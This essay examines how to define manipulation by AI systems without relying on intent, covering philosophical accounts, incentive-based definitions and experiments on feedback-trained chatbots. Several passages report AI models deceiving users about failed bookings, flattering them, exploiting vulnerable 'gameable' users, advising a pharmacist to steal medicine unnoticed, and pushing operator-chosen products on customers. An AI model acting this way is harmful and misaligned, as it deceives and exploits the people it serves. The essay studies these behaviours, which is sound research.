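# Defining manipulation by AI systems without relying on intent

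## What manipulation means and why intent is hard to apply to AI models

Manipulation is a way of influencing what a person believes, feels or chooses. Philosophers usually place it between giving people good reasons and forcing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) illustrates it with familiar tactics such as guilt trips, nagging, peer pressure, emotional blackmail and "gaslighting", which means making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on the manipulator's. No definition that covers all of these is generally accepted.

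Most of that discussion concerns human manipulators. AI models now hold conversations, give advice and sell things, and the text they produce can contain the same tactics. To measure how often this happens, researchers need to define manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes it as influencing someone in order to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and adds that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The problem is difficult partly because most accounts of manipulation between people require the manipulator to intend something, and whether an AI model intends anything is an open question.

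### Four kinds of influence

Suppose a woman wants her partner to clean the house. She could use rational persuasion, which means giving the target (the person whose beliefs, feelings or choices she hopes to influence) reasons to evaluate, such as that friends are coming to dinner and it is his turn. She could use coercion, which means narrowing his options until only one is sensible, by threatening to throw his belongings into the street unless he cleans today. She could use deception, which means planting a false belief. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of someone who gets a partner to clean by lying that the partner's mother is about to visit. Or she could sigh, within his hearing, that her last boyfriend would have noticed the state of the kitchen, so that he feels ashamed and cleans it. Many people would call that manipulation,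 although she has not lied to him or threatened him.

These categories overlap. Susser and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, as do Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Carroll, Chan and colleagues also point out that a manipulator can use only true statements. For example, someone who wants to stop a friend from flying can tell him about real, recent plane crashes.

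The change from manipulation to coercion is gradual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a case from the medical ethicists Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in which a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if her patient refuses a drug. The patient takes it to keep the relationship pleasant. Faden, Beauchamp and King do not call this coercion, because refusing would have been awkward and difficult but not overwhelmingly so. But the doctor also has not convinced him that taking the drug is the best course.

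The line between manipulation and persuasion is harder to draw. People dress up for job interviews, and interviewers respond to a good suit even though it is poor evidence of what a candidate is like on other days. Few interviewers would complain of manipulation. Some influence is therefore neither persuasion nor coercion, but is not manipulation either. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation in terms of bypassing reason, trickery and pressure, and some doubt that any single definition will work.

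### Accounts that require intent

Susser and colleagues define manipulating people as influencing their decisions "intentionally and covertly", by "targeting and exploiting" their vulnerabilities as decision-makers. A vulnerability can be a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as a readiness to follow the crowd, or something particular to one person, such as money worries. They focus on "covertly" because they think hiddenness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. But the definition would still involve intent without the word "intentionally", because "targeting" implies it too. Their definition of online manipulation omits "intentionally" but refers to the use of information technology to influence another person, which assumes that a human is using it.

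Philosophers who don't treat hiddenness as part of manipulation mostly still include intent. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Jason Hanna, who says manipulation involves the intentional use of nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse, and Massimo Renzo, who says it involves intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond to their reasons. Claudia Mills describes it as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, and adds that the manipulator knows they are bad. These writers disagree about what manipulation does to a person, but they more or less agree that the manipulator must intend it or at least know what they are doing.

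The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks that someone can manipulate a person without intending to lead them astray. She describes the *mens rea* of manipulation, a criminal law term for the guilty state of mind that many crimes require, as a mixture of intent and recklessness. The manipulator intends to get the other person to do something and is reckless about the method, with too little concern for that person as an agent who makes up their own mind. A car salesman who says whatever closes the deal would fit this description, even if he didn't set out to mislead anyone, because he doesn't much mind if he does. Baron also holds that manipulators can be unaware that they have the intention.

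Kate Manne takes up this last point with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who she feels pay her too little attention. The presents make the relatives feel guilty. In Manne's telling, it seems right to say both that Joan is trying to make them feel guilty and that she has no conscious intention of doing so. Manne later suggests that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. A defender of conscious intent can reply that Joan is not manipulating anybody. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, people readily describe small children and adults with certain personality disorders as manipulative without crediting them with an elaborate plan.

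This helps with AI models up to a point. If someone can manipulate without realising it, we can call a model's behaviour manipulative without first finding a conscious plan inside the model. But Baron still requires an aim, and Joan, in Manne's example, still has a motive. Her presents look manipulative and not just lavish because she wants attention. Applying either account to a model therefore still requires asking whether the model has aims or motives of any kind.

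### Whether a model intends anything

*Intention* and *intentionality* are easily confused. An intention is a purpose, while intentionality, in philosophy, is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. An agent with a purpose has to represent in some way what it is trying to bring about, so doubts about a system's intentionality lead to doubts about its intentions.

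Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models have only derived intentionality. Their output gets its meaning from people, much as a road sign is about the bend ahead because people use it that way. A model maps inputs to probabilities according to patterns in its training data, then draws its words from those probabilities partly at random, and Keshet denies that this is a choice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. It examines one theory that a model's words carry meaning because the model exploits a mapping between its internal states and the world. The review argues that even if that theory is right, it doesn't establish whether the model does the mapping intentionally.

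Others think that models may well qualify as intentional agents. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an intentional agent as an entity that can act towards goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It considers the objection that a language model gives inconsistent answers to different users, and so may be a "stochastic parrot" that recombines text with no stable beliefs behind it. In response, it cites Levinstein and Herrmann, who call it "a very live possibility" that language models have beliefs, since beliefs might well help a system to predict the next piece of text, which is what language models learn to do. Beliefs might similarly help it to solve problems. Because this argument rests on what would be useful for a model to have, it shows only that the training task does not rule out beliefs. It does not show that any particular model has them, let alone that it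 has the desires that an intention to manipulate would seem to need.

The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Keshet asks whether a model can be morally responsible, in the sense of taking on commitments and owning its acts. Someone who tests a chatbot asks only whether the system steers conversations towards some result. One can consistently hold that a model does steer conversations and that it could never deserve blame. Functional intent is based on this idea, since it defines intent by how a system selects its actions, without claiming anything about consciousness.

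### Finding an intention, if there is one

Even if models have intentions, researchers still have to identify them, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this is harder than it is with animals. Observers have a fair idea of animals' drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating), so they can predict what a dog will do from what it believes about unattended food. Researchers have no such list for language models, and they dispute whether the models have drives at all.

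Intent is also hard to establish in ordinary chat because a model only produces text, so there are no other actions to compare with what it says. If a man says that the ice on a pond will hold but then walks the long way round, his route shows what he really believes. When a chatbot asserts one thing and later its opposite, there is no such action to go by, and it is unclear which statement should count as its belief. Asking the model whether it meant to pressure a customer doesn't solve the problem, since its answer is more text that needs interpreting.

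Carroll and colleagues, approaching the question from engineering, similarly report no consensus on how to measure intent in AI systems, or on how much intent should be enough to classify a behaviour as manipulative. Some of the proposals they review require access to the system's utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are for the system, and to its model of the world. In a language model, any such world model is implicit, so testers cannot inspect it directly. Looking for deception instead does not help, because deceivers are usually defined as intending to cause a belief that they think is false. The tester would therefore have to establish what the model believes as well as what it intends.

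### Borrowing a human being's intent

The intent can sometimes be found in the people behind the model. For example, a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write threatening letters clearly has the required intent, and the chatbot is his tool.

An intent-based definition stops working when nobody intended the influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, notifications and page layouts and keeps whichever ones increase some behaviour, such as buying a product or staying on the site. It could easily settle on methods that people would call manipulative if a human designer had picked them on purpose. The designer may not have foreseen these methods, let alone wanted them. Jongepier and Klenk's introduction to *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022) summarises a chapter on systems that maximise engagement, in which Cappuccio, Sandis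 and Wyatt treat the resulting manipulation as an emergent phenomenon, closer to collective action than to a single person's deed. They do not think it can be traced to any individual's intentions.

One could loosen the intent requirement to cover designers who took too little care, as Baron's notion of recklessness suggests. This gives odd results as a definition of manipulation, though there is a good case for it as a rule about who should pay compensation. If two chatbots sent the same guilt-inducing message to the same person, only the one with the careless designer would have manipulated her, and a tester could not tell from the transcripts which one that was. Carroll and colleagues treat responsibility as a separate question. They study manipulation that no designer intended, and insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build.

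Other responses are to drop the requirement of intent, or to keep it and conclude that machines never manipulate. Some philosophers prefer to say that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that they exert "manipulation-like" influence. A tester could accept the last term if someone defined it.

The definitions that researchers use in practice still include intent. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions "by deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". "Deliberately" can describe a tester's instruction to manipulate, but if nobody has given the model that instruction, the word has to describe the model itself, which raises the dispute about whether models intend anything again.

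### Where a model's manipulation comes from

People commonly worry that fraudsters and propagandists will tell AI models to manipulate others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on this kind of misuse, though it also notes that manipulation could help an AI system evade human oversight. A model engages in *directed manipulation* when it manipulates someone because a user or an operator told it to. An operator is a business that builds a product on a model and writes its standing instructions.

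A model can manipulate people even when its operator didn't ask it to. In *goal-only prompting*, the operator gives the model a goal, such as selling as many subscriptions as possible, but leaves the method open and doesn't mention manipulative means. If the model then manipulates customers, this is *unprompted manipulation*, because the operator asked only for sales.

A model can also manipulate people unprompted, with no commercial goal in its instructions, because it learned to do so in training. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and novels and web pages are full of manipulation, much of it too subtle for developers to filter out. Developers also train systems on human feedback such as approval, clicks or viewing time, which manipulation can increase. A video service might lead viewers into a long series that they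 keep watching only because they have already watched so much of it. A language model might learn to sound authoritative when it is wrong if its raters tend to approve of confident answers.

In practice, these origins mix. An operator's sales target may lead a model to use a trick it learned from old advertising copy. It would be hard to say whether the operator or the training data contributed more, but the customer reads the same words either way.

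### What an assessor needs from a definition

An assessor here means anyone who has to test a model and report whether it manipulates people. Assessors might work for the developer, a government body or an outside auditor. They have practical requirements that a philosopher can ignore.

The definition has to cover manipulation whether a user requests it or the model produces it unprompted. Otherwise, it will miss either models that devise their own pressure tactics or models that run scams for anyone who asks.

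A definition of manipulation also has to exclude accidents. Carroll and colleagues show how easily a definition without intent can include them. If manipulation is any covert and harmful influence that a system's training rewards, then a system that occasionally produces such influence while trying actions more or less at random counts as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues think this is too lax. A requirement of intent would have excluded such cases, so any replacement for it has to exclude them in another way. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), proposes asking whether an influence is *non-accidental*, which need not mean intentional. For example, YouTube's recommender system keeps people watching because it optimises for that, so its influence is non-accidental even if we don't assume it has a mind.

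A definition of manipulation must also exclude honest persuasion. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulative, whether or not it is harmful. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include a tutoring program that chooses the order of a pupil's mathematics exercises. The program's purpose is to change what the pupil believes about mathematics.

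Finally, the assessor has to be able to apply the definition before the model's release. At that stage, the assessor has test conversations and perhaps some experiments with volunteers. An assessor with good access also has training records and can inspect the model's internal workings, but outsiders usually have less. Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let independent researchers study their recommender systems, since the findings might embarrass them. A definition that depends on how users feel about their choices five years later could be correct, but an assessor who must report next month couldn't apply it.

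A working definition of manipulation need not match every ordinary use of the word. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who proposes a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. Anne Barnhill, in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection, suggests that philosophers should spend less time on whether an influence is really manipulation and more on what worries people when they call it that. But an assessor has to count instances of manipulation, and two assessors with the same transcripts should reach roughly the same count.

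### Five cases

The following cases are hypothetical. They differ in who asked for the influence, if anyone did, and in what the target wanted.

- *The instructed scam.* A user orders a model to frighten a pensioner into sending money. The model writes to her that thieves are emptying her bank account and that she has one hour to transfer her savings to a safe one.
- *The sales goal.* An electronics shop instructs its chatbot to sell extended warranties and says nothing about how. The model tells a customer that only three warranties are left at this price, a shortage that it has made up.
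- *The farewell.* A woman tells her companion chatbot, a product that plays the part of a friend, that she is going to bed. It replies that it will be lonely all night without her, though neither she nor the company that runs it asked for anything of the kind.
- *The invented fact.* A patient asks a model about a medicine that his doctor has prescribed, and the model hallucinates a side effect, which is to say that it states a falsehood as if it were established fact. He decides not to take the medicine.
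- *The requested push.* A smoker who has failed to give up several times asks a model to frighten him into quitting. The model describes in detail how a man of his age dies of emphysema.

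## Definitions based on incentives and benefit

An assessor who cannot determine what a model intends may still be able to find out what its developers rewarded. Some researchers have therefore replaced the manipulator's intent, which older definitions relied on, with the manipulator's gain. Gain here means a better score in training, when developers repeatedly adjust the model to improve that score. They may try to lower a loss, which measures mistakes such as failing to predict the next word of a text, or raise a reward, which human raters or other programs give for good outputs. An incentive to influence people exists when influencing them improves the score.

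### A definition borrowed from animal signals

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, proposed a definition along these lines for language agents, meaning AI systems that act only by producing text. Communication from such an agent is manipulative if the human registers something from the agent and then responds in a way that benefits the agent, provided that the response has at least one of these causes:

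- the agent has bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
- the human has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the agent has put pressure on the human by making refusal costly.

The electronics shop's chatbot illustrates each clause. A customer registers something when he reads that only three warranties are left at this price. He responds by buying one because he believes in a shortage that doesn't exist, and this false belief is a faulty mental state. His purchase benefits the chatbot if its developers trained it with a reward for each sale.

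The listed causes come from rival philosophical accounts of manipulation. Kenton and colleagues join them with "or" because each account alone leaves out familiar tactics. For example, the account based on trickery doesn't cover peer pressure or emotional blackmail, and the one based on pressure doesn't cover tricks. A faulty mental state can be a misplaced emotion or desire as well as a false belief.

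The benefit clause is modelled on a definition from biology. Some birds give the alarm call for a predator when there is no predator, and take the food that other animals drop as they flee. A biologist can call this deception without showing that the bird intends to create a false belief. Kenton and colleagues adapt an account by the biologists Searcy and Nowicki, in which a false signal is deceptive if the receiver's response benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal were true. This is *functional* deception, as opposed to *intentional* deception, which also requires the signaller to intend the false belief. Their one change was to include the withholding of a signal. Biologists mostly study rivals and mates, who owe each other no information, but people expect an AI system to cooperate with them.

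In one respect, the idea is easier to apply to AI systems than to animals. Developers choose a model's objective and can look it up, whereas it is hard to measure how much a false alarm adds to a bird's evolutionary fitness.

Without the benefit clause, every falsehood that misled someone would count as manipulation. The patient whose model invents a side effect adopts a false belief and stops taking his medicine, but the model's reward is no higher when patients skip their pills, so Kenton and colleagues would class the reply as an error. They want this distinction because developers might be able to prevent manipulation by changing what benefits the system. Errors have many causes, including chance, and developers may never eliminate them all.

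The same message can be both an error and manipulation, because people can respond to it in more than one way. The patient might also give the answer a thumbs-up because it sounds expert. If the developers train on thumbs-ups, that rating benefits the model, and it results from the same false belief. The reply would then be an error in its effect on the patient's use of the medicine and manipulation in its effect on the rating, so an assessor has to specify which response they are judging.

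Kenton and colleagues concede that their definition is broad. It doesn't require harm, so it can include graphic warnings about smoking, or a joke that works by briefly misleading the listener. They would rather know about such cases and then decide whether to act. The definition is narrower in another way, because it applies only when the human responds. If the pensioner deletes the message about her bank account, the model has not manipulated her. An assessor who sees only the model's side of the conversation therefore lacks some of the evidence the definition requires.

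### Drawing the incentive

To work out whether influencing people would improve a system's score, researchers can draw a *causal influence diagram*, a chart in which arrows run from causes to effects. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses decision nodes for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what it is supposed to maximise, and structure nodes for everything else that matters, including the state of the person the system interacts with. In its example of a recommender system, the decision is which posts to show. The posts influence the user's opinions, both the posts and the opinions influence how much the user clicks, and the clicks are the utility.

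The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over the user's opinions if changing them is a means to more clicks. To check for one, an assessor looks for a path of arrows that starts at the decision, passes through the opinions and ends at the utility. An incentive requires such a path, but a path doesn't guarantee an incentive, which also depends on the numbers in the model. Side effects are not evidence of an incentive. For example, if the posts with the most clicks also make people sleep badly, but tiredness has no effect on clicking, the system has no incentive to spoil people's sleep even though it does so.

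Suppose a recommender chooses one post to show a user today, and gets clicks from him today and tomorrow. A calm post gets 5 clicks today and leaves him as he was, so he clicks 5 times tomorrow. An enraging post gets only 4 clicks today, because he doesn't much like it, but it puts him in a state in which he clicks 8 times tomorrow.

| Post shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
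| Calm | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Enraging | 4 | 8 | 12 |

A system that maximises only today's clicks picks the calm post, which gets 5 clicks to the enraging post's 4, while a system that maximises the total for today and tomorrow picks the enraging post, which gets 12 to the calm post's 10. A designer might instead multiply tomorrow's clicks by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The system then picks the enraging post whenever 4 + 8γ is greater than 5 + 5γ, which means whenever γ is above one third.

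Everitt and colleagues' formal definition separates the effect a post has by changing the user from its other effects. If the enraging post had left the user in the same state as the calm post would have, he would click 4 times today and 5 times tomorrow, for a total of 9 instead of 12. The two-step system therefore has an incentive to control his state. Since the calm post would get 10 clicks, the enraging post is worth showing only because of how it changes him.

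To remedy this, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the original user, as he was before any posts changed him. By that measure, the enraging post scores 9 and the calm post scores 10, so the system picks the calm one. In an essay on causal models of AI safety, Ward, Everitt and colleagues explain that a system with this kind of objective doesn't try to change the user's preferences but may still change them as a side effect, so echo chambers, for instance, could form.

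Learning algorithms can find the two-step strategy on their own. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports simulations with Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action brings in the long run. The algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, which made later recommendations on the same side more successful.

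A short horizon isn't a complete safeguard. As Ward and colleagues point out, people read a post before they decide whether to like it, so a post can affect their mood and produce the reward within a single step. The diagrams also don't show how strong an incentive is, and somebody has to choose the nodes. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person's beliefs and preferences can always be clearly separated, but a diagram may have to treat them as separate nodes.

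### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

When a developer trains a chatbot on its users' ratings, the chatbot's replies affect its reward through their effect on the user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns from this kind of training. Training on real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful, so a second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. Their main chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training.

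The experiments used about 128,000 generated opening prompts across four settings. In the first, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about problems such as drinking or gambling. In the second, they asked for a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. In the third, they asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. In the fourth, they asked political questions.

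At the start, the chatbot behaved well in almost all situations. After a few rounds of training, it told users that failed bookings had gone through, and it agreed with extreme political views. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medicines from work and selling them to pay for more tickets. The chatbot called her plan clever and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

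Because real people differ in whether they reward a therapist for agreeing with them, the researchers divided the therapy users into "gameable" ones, who gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their bad habits, and others who preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their bad habits, while still advising everyone else appropriately. The background notes made gameable users easy to recognise by describing them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. In a follow-up, the notes differed only in whether users liked red or blue, and the chatbot learned to use that preference to tell the groups apart. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by what they said next. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations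 with the others.

Standard benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) would have missed this, because the trained chatbot scored the same as the original when 2% of users were gameable. Attempts at prevention had mixed results. When another model screened harmful conversations out of the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them. It warned one user who wanted film festival tickets that subtitles can be tiring. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the experiment, Carroll (2024) compared the problem to whack-a-mole, because a tactic that developers suppress may return in a subtler form as long as the incentive remains.

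The researchers also let a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, but an assessor who took it as evidence of intent could conclude that the chatbot meant well. The reward records would be evidence against that conclusion, because they show that encouraging a gambler earned higher ratings.

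Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in the Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. They acknowledge that some of their settings are unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who try something harmful on a chatbot's advice don't usually rate the chatbot more highly afterwards. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in products.

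### Approval from real users

Developers have since used the approval of real people as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta used the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people leave on replies from the company's assistant. Only about one message in a thousand receives one. The team trained a model to predict which replies would, and used its predictions as part of a chatbot's reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than a version trained without them. Its tone became bubblier, and it did somewhat worse on helpfulness and safety. When the team pushed this training too far, chatbots began signing off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often leave a heart when ending a conversation.

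It is debatable whether such a sign-off is manipulative. The heart benefits the system in Kenton and colleagues' sense. But the sign-off pressures nobody, and at most it deceives people about whether the software is fond of them.

A more serious case occurred in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings therefore probably contributed, though nobody isolated their effect. Before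 the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it.

In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The short-sighted system was harmless in the example with the two posts, but with flattery it is the harmful one, because flattery pleases people at once and any damage comes later. Still, a longer horizon isn't always safer. Carroll and colleagues note that no recommender can get a person addicted in a single step, but one that optimises over many steps might.

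Mixed rewards like Meta's and OpenAI's also make it harder to tell what benefits a system. A fawning reply can score higher on user approval but lower on safety, so whether it earns more reward overall depends on how the developer weights the scores. People outside the company usually don't know the weights.

### When incentive and behaviour come apart

A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and never do it. Possible reasons, according to Carroll and colleagues, include too little training, too little capacity, and a learning process that settles on another strategy. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) shows that the outcome can vary with model size and setting. Eshuijs and colleagues trained 11 chat models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in versions of three of Williams and colleagues' settings, and made half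 of the users gameable. In the therapy setting, larger models singled out gameable users for harmful encouragement less often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited users more when users asked a general-purpose chatbot about trying something harmful (0.81) or about politics (0.72).

Within each setting the reward worked the same way for every model, so it can't explain these differences by itself. A chatbot in the therapy or advice setting could also raise its rating by harmless means, such as asking the user a question. Earlier safety training mattered too. In the training method that Eshuijs and colleagues used, a model tries several replies to the same prompt and learns from the better ones, so training can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces. Two mid-sized models without safety training became about as exploitative in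 the therapy setting as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size as those two showed little or no exploitation.

The wording of the setting also affected the results. Larger models seemed better at heeding explicit warnings, such as being told that they were therapists, but also better at noticing from a user's tone that he wanted validation. When the researchers gave the general-purpose chatbot a therapist's role and an explicit description of the vulnerable users, and removed the differences in writing style, its results came close to those of the therapy setting. All of these models are small by current standards, and the pattern may not hold for the largest ones. Still, an assessor clearly cannot predict what a model will do just from knowing how the company rewarded it.

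Manipulation can also occur where there was no incentive to influence anyone. Suppose the companion chatbot learned its line about being lonely all night from romantic novels in its training data. Predicting those novels accurately lowered its loss, but readers' reactions did not affect the loss. In a causal influence diagram, the path from the prediction to the loss would not pass through a person. The woman who wants to go to bed may still stay up because of the line. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the line is an error unless a later stage of training rewarded the chatbot for keeping people online.

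That seems wrong, because the chatbot will probably say something similar tomorrow night. The benefit clause was meant to exclude accidents, but it also excludes learned imitation. Carroll and colleagues suggest looking at the whole training set-up, including the data, not only at the objective. This would help an assessor trace where the chatbot's line came from, but if any pattern in the training text counts as an incentive, then everything else the model has learned also came from an incentive.

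Useful systems often need an incentive to influence people. If the tutoring program discussed earlier has the same payoffs as the recommender, an easy exercise earns 5 points now and 5 later, while a hard one earns 4 now and 8 later because the pupil has learned from it. A two-step optimiser sets the hard exercise, as a good teacher would, and its diagram looks the same as that of the recommender that enrages people. Under Everitt and colleagues' remedy, the tutor's reward would depend on the marks that the original, untaught pupil would have got, so it would have no incentive to teach him.

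Kenton and colleagues can argue that their definition excludes the tutor because knowing some algebra is not a faulty mental state. But the definition then relies on its list of causes to distinguish manipulation from teaching, and the benefit clause only rules out accidental effects.

### Whose benefit counts

In the instructed scam, the pensioner's money would go to the user who ordered the message. Kenton and colleagues set such malicious use aside to concentrate on behaviour that no human intended. An assessor who must also count directed manipulation needs to know whether the benefit clause covers it.

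The definition requires the *pensioner's response* to benefit the model. Developers reward models for following instructions, but this doesn't meet the requirement, because the model earns that reward by writing the message, whether she then sends her savings or ignores it. If the developers also penalised the model for helping fraudsters, writing the scam message would go against its reward, and the definition would class the message as an error. Oddly, stronger training to refuse such requests would then weaken the case for calling a lapse manipulation.

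A second approach is to look for the benefit in the model's present task instead of its past training. The user has set a goal, and the pensioner's payment would achieve it. The shop's sales target can be read the same way. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, show that such goals affect what models do without retraining. They recorded which of two options a model recommended to simulated customers by default, then used instructions hidden from the customer to tell it to promote the other option. Across nine open models, 13.9% of replies pushed the other option without the goal and 54.1% with it. The figure rose to 69.3% when the instructions also offered the model 100 points for success and told it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared. The points existed only as words in the prompt, and the advice to consider the customer's fears may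 explain some of the rise.

Not all of this was manipulation, because a reply can push an option by honest argument. But the goal also led models to use what customers had disclosed about themselves as a reason to accept the option. The goal increased this exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was extremely tight than for those who said it was no issue. Like rewards in training, the goal didn't determine a model's behavior by itself. GPT-6.1-sol, one of the closed models in the study, pushed the operator's option in at most 2.1% of its replies.

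Defining benefit by the assigned task therefore covers both the scam and the invented shortage. It doesn't cover the farewell, because nobody had given the companion chatbot a goal. For such cases, Kenton and colleagues suggest that an assessor could infer an objective from how a system behaves in situations unlike its training. A chatbot that reliably finds ways to keep people talking might then count as having the objective of prolonging conversations. This approach risks circularity, because if we infer what benefits a model from the results it regularly produces, every regular result becomes a benefit. Even a patient's false beliefs about his medicine would count as a benefit to the model if it misinformed patients often enough.

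The assessor could instead accept a gain to anybody. The scammer's money, the shop's sale and the extra minutes on the companion company's app would all qualify, and the assessor would not need to ask whether software can gain anything. In the requested push, the beneficiary is the smoker, who is both the user and the target. But somebody gains from almost any influence. If the patient's insurer saves money when he skips his medicine, the invented side effect also has a beneficiary, so the clause no longer excludes errors. To exclude them again, the assessor would have to add a condition that the model produces the message partly because of its effect on people, and a definition with that condition may not need a benefit clause.

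## Definitions based on why the influence occurs

The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson propose a condition of this kind in *Manipulative Machines* (2022), a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's collection. They want to define manipulation by the influence itself rather than the manipulator's state of mind. But removing intention from the usual definitions without other changes would classify all sorts of things as manipulators.

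Defining manipulation as any influence that falls short of good reasoning would include too much. A streak of mud that someone mistakes for a crack gives him a false belief, but nobody would say the mud manipulated him. People can also influence others by accident. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short version of the chapter's argument, describes Daniel, who has been sober for three months since leaving a relationship that revolved around heavy drinking. At dinner with friends, he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he suddenly longs to get drunk and relive the early days. The stranger has changed what Daniel wants without giving him a reason to want it, but has not manipulated him.

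### The explanation condition

Pepp and colleagues deal with these cases by adding a requirement about causes. Suppose a behaviour or feature of X (a person, animal, institution or machine) influences Y in a certain way. This is manipulation only if the behaviour or feature is "partly explained by its tendency to have that influence", either on Y or on others like Y in the relevant respects.

The mud fails this test because its power to alarm people has nothing to do with how it got there. The stranger fails it too, because Daniel's reaction doesn't help explain why the stranger's face looks the way it does.

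An advertising algorithm can meet this condition. Suppose one shows two versions of an advertisement to 1,000 people each. The plain version sells 30 items. The other adds a countdown clock that restarts whenever the page reloads, and it sells 50. The algorithm keeps the clock because of the 20 extra sales, which come from a false sense of urgency. Nobody at the company needs to have thought about urgency. The condition mentions others who resemble the target because the next visitor has never seen the page, and the clock is there because of how earlier visitors like him reacted.

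The fact that the algorithm kept the clock for its effect on buyers is not enough to make the clock manipulative. A sharper photograph, kept because it let buyers see what they were getting, would also meet the explanation condition. If that condition were sufficient, the tutoring program discussed earlier would count as a manipulator too, because it chooses exercises for their effect on a pupil's beliefs. Pepp and colleagues therefore offer the condition as a necessary one, to combine with an account of which influences are objectionable. They could take that account from Allen Wood, who looks at what an influence does to rational agency, or from Anne Barnhill, who looks at whether it makes people fall short of ideals for belief, desire and emotion.

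This approach avoids the problem of deciding whose benefit counts. The patient's insurer may save money when he stops taking his medicine, but the saving is no part of why the side effect was invented, so it is irrelevant. In the instructed scam, the user tells the model to write a frightening message because frightened people send money. The message's tendency to frighten people therefore explains why it was written, through the user's plan, regardless of what the model's training rewarded.

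### What people mean by a manipulative machine

Pepp and colleagues consider three ways to understand the common complaint that algorithms manipulate people. One is that the complaint is literally true in the ordinary sense of "manipulate". The existing concept of manipulation would then have to cover influencers without intentions, which most philosophical accounts exclude.

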